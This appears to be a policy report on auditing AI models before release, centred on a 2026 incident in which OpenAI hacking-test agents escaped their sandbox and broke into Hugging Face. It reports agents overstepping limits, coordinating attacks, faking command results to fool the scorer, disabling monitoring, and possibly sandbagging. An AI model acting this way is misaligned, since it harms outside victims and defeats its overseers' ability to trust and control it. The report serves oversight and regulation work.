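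A bigger difficulty is that the grader relied on the chain of thought, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the grader missing more misbehaviour. Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, the forecasting study's first author, was "very worried" that Astra was underperforming on safety tasks it doesn't like. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for three days, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

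### What outsiders can check

OpenAI employees wrote the forecasting study, and outsiders can't repeat its main test because it uses private conversations. They can run a weaker version on WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their transcripts.

When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models, their forecasts of how often the models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would have less of a given fault in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use WildChat to get a rough idea of which faults are common. Outside auditors usually can't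 see a model's chain of thought, but leaving it out raised the average error on deceptive and similar behaviour only from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

WildChat is a poor guide to newer uses. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that forecasts based on WildChat were much less accurate for faults involving tools and longer tasks.

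Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Their ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, for the 11 models that appeared in both. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both methods may be measuring general quality more than dangerous tendencies, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They also couldn't check the other companies' models against real use, because those companies keep their conversations private too.

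### First releases, new uses and rare harms

Deployment simulation takes place before a release, but each forecast needs records of how people used a previous model. The list of faults includes calculator hacking because GPT-5.1 did it in conversations with real users. Monitoring after one release therefore improves the tests before the next, a benefit that critics of late audits tend to overlook.

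A company with no earlier product has no such records. It could use WildChat, or give a small group of people access first, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model. But those first users would be exposed to any problems the other tests had missed.

New uses cause a similar problem for experienced companies. If a chatbot gained the ability to make payments, replaying a million past conversations would reveal little about mistaken payments, because few of them contain requests to pay for anything. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method can cope with a sudden change in what models can do. The method also generates only one reply per conversation, so it can't track how a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions over several weeks. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but those estimates measured how often faults occur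 in individual replies.

Using a model internally before release can supply some of the missing evidence. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after several incidents, and built new tests from the failures it had seen. Versions that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in later use. Starting with internal use protects the public, though an agent can still do damage inside the company that built it.

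OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

Researchers could improve their odds of finding rare failures by replaying more of the riskiest conversations and then adjusting the estimate to account for the oversampling. This would not reveal a failure that only a new kind of request can trigger, so Williams and colleagues want developers to keep using adversarial tests for rare and severe harms.

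## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face during a test

An adversarial test can itself do harm. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its AI agents could hack, hundreds of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI ran the test as a safety measure, to help it decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

### The test and the break-in

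The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret code. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. About 95% of the agents involved in the break-in used a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

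The table combines Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) with two accounts from OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal OpenAI software service during a test | OpenAI staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
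| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Regained contact with each other and access to the internet | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and responded |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI asked whether its data was affected |
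| 19–20 July | Gained full control of a group of OpenAI research computers | OpenAI investigated an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face found that the intruder had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but had not tampered with the public models. OpenAI later added that its agents had downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) also reported that the agents had used four accounts on other services after finding the login details exposed online.

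Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker, so it used a freely downloadable model on its own computers instead.

### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face nine days after its agents first got in, but its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. On 27 June they traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the internal service to exchange messages, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken over the service. Testing resumed two days later, although the leaders handling the incident did not understand the significance of the messages.

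The break-in came from later runs, so stopping the June run would not by itself have prevented it. But OpenAI had two weeks to investigate why supposedly isolated agents were communicating, and it could have postponed the July tests until it knew. It now accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI also had software that reads an agent's chain of thought and flags misbehaviour. It monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

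That claim is plausible but flattering, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it had learned from this incident, so the monitor should do well on it. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and the June alert had given OpenAI far more than a day to act. Still, the missing monitor is harder to excuse than the missing filters. A filter that blocks attacks lowers the score the test is meant to measure, but a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff need not affect the score.

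OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### What outside investigators found

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. This was a post-hoc audit of the agents' conduct. It did not judge OpenAI's safeguards against any standard, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

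They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical but took part anyway, while a few refused.

The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could fool it. This corrected OpenAI's statement of 21 July that the agents were after the test's solutions. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret code for any task, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject codes obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

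The difference in motive affects the remedy. If the agents had only been trying to get the solutions, OpenAI could have addressed the problem by hiding the solutions better. But agents that try to deceive whatever checks their work can undermine any test, and any audit that relies on the records.

The investigators examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found faked results in at least 96, where an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the fakes they found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

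### How far to trust the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, and the investigators substantially revised their report. To check whether this set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that agents in the set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board.

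Wijk and colleagues could not examine everything that mattered. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own computers. Nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. The seven agreed questions covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the test, but not how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also could not run experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

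The audit also excluded the question of whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. Two outsiders, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, soon found evidence that it was. In late August, they searched the open web for signs of unauthorised agents and found more than 15,000 edits on a German site for programmers, where OpenAI agents had been sharing ways to cheat on tasks since May, according to The Next Web. OpenAI had known for weeks but had not announced it. The outsiders' search was an external audit done without any access, and it found activity that the first audit had no mandate to look for, despite its unusually deep access.

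There was also too much material for a few people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read them all. Three people reading eight hours a day would take more than seven years.

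The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They spot-checked its work, but it produced well over a thousand pages, and they often had to trust its conclusions. It made errors that they took some time to catch. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too charitable. They noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have detected one. Having an unrelated model analyse a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check. OpenAI could have run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did, without sending confidential data to another company.

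Critics objected that the investigation was not independent because OpenAI had too much control over it. The company chose the dates, supplied the data and about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and could remove any non-public information from the report. It will also decide whether to invite the same investigators next time. The investigators took no payment, and said that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One of those redactions covered how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, information that might have helped to explain the model's behaviour.

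The report is good evidence of what the agents did, particularly where it contradicts OpenAI's first account. The investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI took reasonable care, so the report is not evidence that it did.

### Why "before release" did not mean "before harm"

An AI agent can act on other computers while its developer is still testing it, so its first test with access to a live network is already a kind of use. The 2020 argument for auditing during development assumes that a system does no harm until it reaches the public, which is reasonable for a photo booth in a workshop but not for such an agent. The sandbox was supposed to stop the agents from reaching other computers, but they found previously unknown weaknesses in it.

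The test conditions were also more dangerous than those of a normal release. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into computing infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. An audit of the finished product could therefore have given an accurate, reassuring result that did not apply to the test.

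OpenAI could have examined the test plan before running the test. A foresight analysis could not have listed the unknown weaknesses, but it could have included the possibility that an agent would reach the internet, without specifying how. OpenAI had reason to take that possibility seriously. According to The Decoder, METR had documented 44 incidents at AI companies in May in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes.

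ExploitGym's creators had also suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes. This turned out to matter a great deal. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. A task from that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

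(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI could have removed those tasks or told the agents that they could stop if a task seemed impossible. It could also have run far fewer agents at once, or given each less time, since agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the message board. However, a run with 20 agents might have been harmless, and OpenAI might have learned nothing from it about how a thousand behave together. It is safer to increase the number of agents in steps and have somebody check each step before the next, much as a developer can open a new product to 1% of its users first.

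### Why laws triggered by release can miss internal use

Many AI rules take effect when a company releases a model or puts it on the market, so they would never have applied to the prototype. Kwon and Casper (2026) described this weakness in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* six months before the break-in. They examined laws and proposals in the United States and the European Union and found three gaps.

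- **Scope.** A law may not make clear whether it covers use inside the company. Under one proposed US federal law, regulators could enforce the rules only after an external release. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 do address internal use, but leave key words such as "extensively" undefined.
- **Timing.** Companies can change internal systems continuously, with no new version to trigger a review. The two state laws require summaries of internal use every quarter. OpenAI began training the new models in May and June, and had shut the prototype down by late July. If a company reported at the end of June and again at the end of September, the whole break-in would fall between two reports.
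- **Information.** A released product attracts complaints, press coverage and outside tests. Regulators usually know about an internal system only what the company tells them.

The break-in became public quickly because Hugging Face is a technology company and could detect it. A hospital or a small business might not have noticed. OpenAI did not identify its role until four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

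Extending these laws to internal deployment would help, but might still not cover a case like this one. Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment, in which a system does useful work for the company, from development, and a prototype taking a test arguably belongs to development. A rule would cover such a test more reliably if it depended on what the model can do and which systems it might reach, whatever the company calls the activity.

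### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

The EU's AI Act excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market or into service. OpenAI was testing a prototype it never planned to sell, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

There are also good arguments that the Act does apply. Its exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents acted on another company's live systems. Article 2(6) separately exempts scientific research, but Kwon and Casper read it as applying only if a system was developed and put into service solely for research, and OpenAI also tests models to prepare them for sale. They add that the Act covers systems a company puts into service for its "own use", which suggests that a model need not be on sale to be covered. GPT-5.6 Sol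 is also not a research prototype, although it accounted for only a small part of the attack.

The Act's effect on developers depends on whether its exemption is judged by the test OpenAI planned or the one that took place. If it is judged by the plan, a developer with a badly sealed sandbox keeps its exemption and has little reason under the Act to improve the seal. Under the other reading, a developer doesn't learn that the rules applied until its agents have escaped, which is too late to meet any duty to assess the risk in advance. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by stating which dangerous tests the Act covers from the start.

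The European Commission has acted as though the Act applies. Its AI Office asked OpenAI for information after deciding that the company's voluntary disclosures were insufficient, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). It sent similar questions to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. The Commission might open formal investigations that month, which could lead to fines, though the decision could be delayed until January, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

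### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November and did not need a special AI law to do so. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. The state wants a judge to declare this conduct a public nuisance, order OpenAI to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

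The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators full details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, that it had been open about the incident, and that it would keep working with the attorney general.

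Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The alert of 27 June and METR's findings in May support that view. In OpenAI's favour, the company had built a sandbox and repaired the weaknesses it found in early July, and it could not have known about the ones the agents used next. The court has not yet ruled.

The lawsuit shows why public enforcement can matter when a victim is reluctant to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had said there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Companies have more reason to take care during tests if they expect a state to sue over such incidents.

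But the lawsuit could also make companies more secretive. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including a report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Companies may publish fewer candid reports if those reports can be used as evidence against them, unless the law requires them to report.

### Assessors who work inside AI companies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent assessors work inside AI companies, usually in their offices, with access similar to an employee's. Most external evaluators test frontier models remotely before release. They see how a model answers, but not who monitors it inside the company, which systems it can access or what happens after an alert.

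The practice has precedents in nuclear power, banking and meat production. METR first tried it with an AI developer in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks looking for ways around some of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The investigation at OpenAI was the second trial. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host such assessors, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised a continuing arrangement.

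Charnock and colleagues recommend that the assessors examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models behave as intended throughout their development.

1. The company and the assessors agree in advance on access, security and legal protection.
2. The assessors work continuously and can ask for any relevant information. If the company refuses, it has to explain why.
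3. They publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company can remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the assessors state whether any removal affects their conclusions.
4. A senior employee answers for the company's response, and the company publishes its plans for the recommendations it accepts.
5. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if the company still does not deal with them.

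These terms would have fixed several weaknesses in the investigation at OpenAI. The assessors could have looked at the events of May, traced the attack on OpenAI's own computers and asked whether its safeguards were adequate. They would also have known the systems beforehand, whereas the actual investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI eight days after the company's public disclosure.

An assessor reviewing the monitoring in June might even have helped prevent the break-in by asking for a list of every unmonitored activity. The list would have included tests in which agents practised hacking with their filters off. An outsider with no deadline for the test results may be more likely to make this simple request.

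Companies may hesitate to let assessors in because assessors take up staff time and may see trade secrets or discover something that leads to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. Assessors who spend years in a company's offices may also grow sympathetic to it, which is a reason to rotate them.

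The greater difficulty is that the arrangement so far depends on promises, and the company still decides whether to stop a test. Quarterly reports are too slow for an attack that takes three days, so assessors would need to immediately alert someone with the authority to act. OpenAI's on-call staff were already in that position on 27 June, and they let the test continue.

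## The US order of June 2026 on testing AI models before release

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, government testers can examine a powerful model before its release if the developer agrees, but the order gives them no power to delay or block the release. They have less authority than the OpenAI staff who could have stopped the June test.

### What the order asks of developers

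Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals only with a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It leaves the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency share the lead in setting up the tests. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, although it houses CAISI, which Gizmodo describes as the federal government's main AI testing unit. CAISI tells the public about models' capabilities, whereas the order makes its own benchmarking process classified.

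A developer that takes part goes through three steps.

1. It asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. It works with the government to choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

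The order limits the government's head start over the partners to 30 days and sets no minimum. The public usually gets a model after the partners do, so the delay before public release can exceed 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. An earlier draft reportedly allowed a head start of up to 90 days, according to TechTarget. Even the lightest of the four audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose takes weeks to a few months.

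A high score makes a model "covered", but the order sets no score at which a developer should delay release. It also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. David Sacks, a White House adviser, and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for that language, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). No decision about release has to depend on the tests, so they lack part of what Birhane and colleagues require of an audit.

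### The unpublished framework

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials had finished the detailed framework by its August deadline. On 4 August they went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House planned to give the details only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

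Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that even the companies at the meeting could not photograph the framework and had to rely largely on memory. One source described its definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The final copy had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before release. In October, a new federal task force said developers must report security incidents.

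Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do well on them. Raji and Buolamwini withheld their test photographs from the facial analysis companies for a similar reason. But secrecy about who should submit a model, and when, mainly prevents outsiders from noticing that a company has not done so. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticising "secret, voluntary rules". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right also wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

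No test results under the order appear to be public. The order directs officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and does not require them to tell anyone else. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the testing has found a dangerous fault or led a developer to change or delay a model.

### How the government withdrew two models anyway

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it exported the models or gave any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic disabled both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export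 Controls Directive”*, presumably because it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones.

The controls lasted nearly three weeks. The Commerce Department lifted them after Anthropic worked with the government to strengthen security. The announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks" but gave no findings. DW reported that Fable 5 would be available again worldwide the next day.

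This episode makes the June order look less voluntary. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was deciding who could use the newest models, while a White House official said it did not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). Both accounts could be true, because a company that needs no formal approval may still hesitate to refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

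Informal pressure of this kind can prevent harm, but it gives developers little guidance. Amsterdam had said before its welfare pilot what would make it stop the pilot, but Anthropic had no published test to pass, so other developers could not learn from its case exactly which fault to fix. Officials could also use the same pressure for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Which government tests first

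Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has typically tested leading models before their release. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September.

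A second tester is valuable because it may find what the first missed. Suppose each team has a 70% chance of finding a particular fault. One team alone would miss it 30% of the time, but two teams working independently would both miss it only 9% of the time. The benefit is smaller if they use similar tests. Making the British testers wait does little harm if they still have time before the release. If the US review takes up all the available time, they can test the model only after it is public.

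In October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). A month later, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at an independent Commerce Department centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which put the independence of American testers in question too. This does not show that anyone changed a result, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the results are secret.

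### When the duties begin in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. By the time it deploys a new model, the developer must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

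If a developer publishes a worrying assessment at the same time as it launches the model, nobody outside the company will have had a chance to act on it before the launch. The law does not let state officials block the launch, but the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

Developers must also report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. These reports come too late to prevent the incident they describe, though they may prevent another.

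The EU AI Act gives officials more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, which can be before release. Once such a model is on the EU market, the developer must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

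Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval to launch a model, so officials will usually use these powers after release.

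| | When the duty applies | What the developer has to do | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Never, because taking part is voluntary | Nothing, though it may offer access up to 30 days before partners get the model | The developer |
| California's SB 53 | At or before deployment, and after an incident | Publish its risk assessments and report incidents | The developer, though the state can seek penalties |
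| EU AI Act | Notification at the training threshold, other main duties once the model is on the market | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report incidents | The developer beforehand, while the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model, usually afterwards |

None of the three requires a developer to wait for official approval, as the makers of many medical devices must. The EU can still withdraw a model to stop continuing harm, but this power is much weaker for a model anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. Only a decision before release can keep a dangerous version of such a model out of circulation.

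The prospect of a penalty may also make a developer more careful beforehand. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $30 billion and expects a new model to add 10%. Delaying the launch by a month to fix a fault would cost it about $250 million. The largest EU fine would be $900 million, so the fine alone would justify the delay if the company thought it had more than a 28% chance of paying it. A $1 million penalty in California would not justify the delay, though it may be enough to make the company publish a report, which costs far less.

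### What the power to stop a release is worth

A test before release prevents harm only if three things happen:

share of dangerous releases prevented = share tested × chance that the test finds the danger × chance that someone then stops or fixes the model

Suppose developers submit 80% of dangerous models, the tests find the danger in 70% of those, and developers act on half of the findings. Testing then prevents 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 28% of the dangerous releases. Tests that find 90% of the dangers would raise this to 36%. If the tests stayed the same but an official could stop a release, so that somebody acted on 95% of findings, it would rise to 53%.

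The comparison depends on these figures, which are invented. If developers already acted on nearly every finding, better tests would help more than new powers. Developers have reasons to act, including fear of lawsuits and another export control letter. But competition also gives them a reason to launch, and OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users in April 2025 despite its own testers' unease.

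An official with the power to stop a release could mistakenly block a harmless model and deprive people of something useful. Blocking a model with strong hacking skills could also hurt defenders, who may need it to find weaknesses before attackers do. A binding test therefore needs a stated standard, a deadline and a way to appeal. The order has none of these, which is reasonable for a voluntary scheme, but Congress would need to add them to make the scheme binding.

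### The case for voluntary testing

The order's most easily shown advantage is speed. The administration had a framework two months after the order. A Senate bill for mandatory reviews, introduced the previous September, had still not become law when Trump signed the order. CAISI's parent department had agreed in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the order's voluntary, phased approach because it puts protecting critical infrastructure first.

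Cooperation may also produce better tests, because developers know their models best and the NSA knows about attacks it cannot describe publicly. A willing developer can explain a strange result or provide a version of the model without its usual filters, but one that fears a ban may hand over only what the law demands. The administration has continued to favour cooperation. When it announced a further order and an industry accord in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

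The formula gives a rough idea of how strong this argument is. Suppose a binding law means that every model is tested and somebody acts on 95% of findings, but resentful developers make the tests less effective. Binding tests still prevent more than the 28% in the voluntary example unless the chance of finding a danger falls from 70% to below about 29%. Less cooperation could lower it that far if testers depended on developers for almost everything, but a law could require access to the model and its records.

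Voluntary testing can also give a government access to models built abroad that it may have no power to demand. Britain's institute has tested American models this way. But September's request showed how easily such access could be lost, since another government can ask the developers to withhold it. The EU has more power over American companies because they want to sell there, but little over a foreign model that its developer never offers in Europe.

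### The case for binding tests

The simplest argument for a legal duty is that the least careful developer is the most likely to decline testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, warns of gaps if major developers refuse to take part, the definition of covered models is too narrow or the review is too short. A high participation rate could be misleading if the few models left out were the most dangerous.

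Senator Josh Hawley supported the order but told Roll Call (2026) that he would go further. His bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department carry out mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI, also called voluntary reviews insufficient and wants Congress to legislate.

OpenAI has also asked for stricter rules, arguing that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety. The Decoder suggests that this reflects both real concern and commercial interest, since mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the US market. These effects are a reason to limit mandatory reviews to the most capable models and to help small developers with the cost, but they do little to justify exempting the most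 capable models.

The Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers. Voluntary testing already creates this risk, and compulsory testing increases it. The more models agencies test, the more a thief could gain from breaking in, so the testers' own security needs an audit as well.

### When a passed test gives false assurance

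People may assume a model is safe in general because the government has tested it, although the order's tests concern only cyberattacks. They don't measure whether a model flatters vulnerable users or helps someone make a biological weapon. The AI Now Institute argues that, judging by what has leaked, the framework leaves out many core AI safety concerns. A model that underperforms because it recognises the test might also score too low to be "covered", and so escape closer examination.

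False assurance can cancel the benefit of a test. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and testing stops seven of them. Only three of the 93 models that pass are dangerous, so a pass is evidence of safety. But if customers trust the pass and use each model four times as widely, those three do as much harm as 12 would have done without the test, more than the original 10.

An accurate review of a release can also miss the setting in which harm occurs. The government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July. Two days later, OpenAI's agents, most of them running an unreleased prototype, began their attack on Hugging Face.
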